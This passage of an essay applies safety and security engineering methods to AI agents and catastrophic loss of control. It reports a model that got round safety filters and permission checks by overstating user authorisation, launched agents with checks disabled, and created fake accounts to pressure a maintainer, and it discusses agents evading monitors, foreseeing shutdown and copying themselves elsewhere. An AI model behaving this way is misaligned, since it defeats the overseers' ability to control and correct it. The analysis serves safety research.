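An agent could also misbehave too rarely for tests to reveal it. If it misbehaved in 1 task out of 10,000, then 1,000 independent trials would have a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a company that ran 100,000 tasks a day would have about ten cases daily. Machinery can fail that rarely too, but an agent could choose to misbehave on the tasks where it would do the most damage.

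Published evidence on current models shows rule-breaking more than organised opposition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. The company found no long-term strategic deception. But it also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection, so a monitor finding nothing is weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

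Organisations have experience with insiders who may work against them. One of Byrnes's readers argued that if 99.9% of the copies of an AI in a data centre were aligned, keeping them safe would be like building a reliable institution out of unreliable people, a problem people know something about. That experience would help little if every copy had the same hidden aim.

### Joining safety and security

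Engineers have traditionally left accidents to safety specialists and attacks to security specialists, whose advice can conflict. A safety specialist wants the doors to unlock when the fire alarm sounds so that people can leave, while a security specialist worries that a thief will set off the alarm to get in.

Khlaaf describes a way to combine safety and security analysis, called security-informed safety. Analysts treat a threat as one type of hazard and carry out threat modelling within a larger safety assessment. They then use what they learn about possible attacks in their analysis of harm to the public. Barrett and colleagues add that STAMP works equally well for security losses, because a safety constraint can fail through malice as well as accident.

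For the billing company, this means asking two questions at each point in the control structure.

| Point in the structure | A safety specialist asks | A security specialist asks |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How could they be wrong? | Who could fake them, and what would they gain? |
| The agent's summary | What might it leave out by mistake? | What would it leave out to get a change accepted? |
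| The command to stop the agent | Could it arrive late or get lost? | Could the agent see it coming and start a copy elsewhere? |

The two kinds of question lead to different fixes. A company that worries only about a lost command might send it twice. If it also worries that an agent might prepare for the command, it would send the command by a route the agent cannot observe.

Another conflict is that safety improves when companies share information about their near misses and weak controls, but the same information could help an attacker, including an AI system that can read it. Carlucci and colleagues want AI companies to report figures such as how long they take to act on an alert and how many exceptions they have made to an agent's restrictions. As a compromise, they propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

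Safety methods differ in how well they handle an adversary. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which Carlucci and colleagues used to study gradual drift, assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. STPA handles adversaries better because its analysts assume the worst case and do not need to know how likely an attack is. Its weakness is that analysts examine only the routes they have drawn on a diagram, and an agent can open new ones. During a UK test, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, a route that probably would not have appeared on a diagram of that test.

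### When there is no accident to learn from

Safety engineers have improved their methods largely by studying disasters. AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale that alignment researchers fear most, and some of them think humanity might not get a chance to learn from the first one.

The lack of precedent makes risk very hard to quantify. Analysts usually split an event into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Carlucci and colleagues note that the risk research group SaferAI has done this for cyberattacks that use AI, drawing on a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and decades of data on real attacks. For a catastrophic loss of control, there is no established list of steps and there are no past cases, and tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are too immature to make up for the missing data. The absence of past cases is not very reassuring,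 since the newest models have had little time to cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear engineers had a milder version of this problem. They had to estimate the risk of severe accidents before they had seen many, but they could calculate it from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers cannot do the same with a model. Nuclear engineers also got second attempts. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ruined a reactor, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and the industry then changed how it trained operators and designed control rooms.

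Spacecraft are closer to the case Byrnes worries about, because engineers usually cannot repair a probe after launch. But the loss of a probe is still limited. After the Mars Polar Lander crashed, NASA studied what had gone wrong, and in 2008 it landed a closely related craft, Phoenix.

Byrnes expects no such second attempt with AI that can outperform people at almost everything. Developers can run some tests safely beforehand, but at some point AI systems will for the first time spread around the world on their own, invent powerful technologies, and have a real opportunity to take control permanently. If they make the wrong choice then, people may be unable to correct it.

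One reply is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from small errors before they face large ones. Byrnes answers by analogy that someone who fears a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on up to full size. Manhattan Project physicists considered this danger and relied on calculation to rule it out before the first test.

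The analogy is persuasive about tests run without a theory. Small tests guided by a theory are more useful than the analogy suggests, because they can show that the theory is wrong while mistakes still do little harm. Byrnes's own account of good engineering recommends using tests this way. Small errors also reveal weaknesses in organisations. After the security-test incidents of 2026, Anthropic changed how it asks outside testers to set up and monitor their work, and those changes would also help with a more capable model. But an incident in which a model ignored a boundary provides little information about what a far more capable system would do with a chance to seize control.

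The lack of precedent is most damaging to methods that need probabilities, such as quantitative fault trees and integrity levels. STPA needs no failure rates, and analysts can carry it out before the system exists. When analysts of an aircraft or a chemical plant overlook a hazard, a minor accident often reveals it later, and investigators can use CAST to find out why the controls did not work. Analysts of advanced AI cannot learn from a minor accident first if the overlooked hazard leads straight to an irreversible disaster.

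Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to AI far more capable than people, and point out that there can be no evidence yet. Despite these objections, Byrnes regards engineers' practices as "the bare minimum". Byrnes thinks they would turn a hopeless task into a very difficult one, but does not know how to apply them to advanced AI.

The work would also be slow and expensive. A reader with long experience of large computer systems observed that once a system works about 99.9% of the time, each further improvement costs far more than the last and requires adding fewer features and making changes more slowly. Companies in a race have strong reasons to avoid that expense and delay, and Byrnes doubts that any existing AI company has the culture, the time or even the desire to do such work. Engineers would normally postpone the launch of a crewed spacecraft if they could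 not show that it would work the first time.
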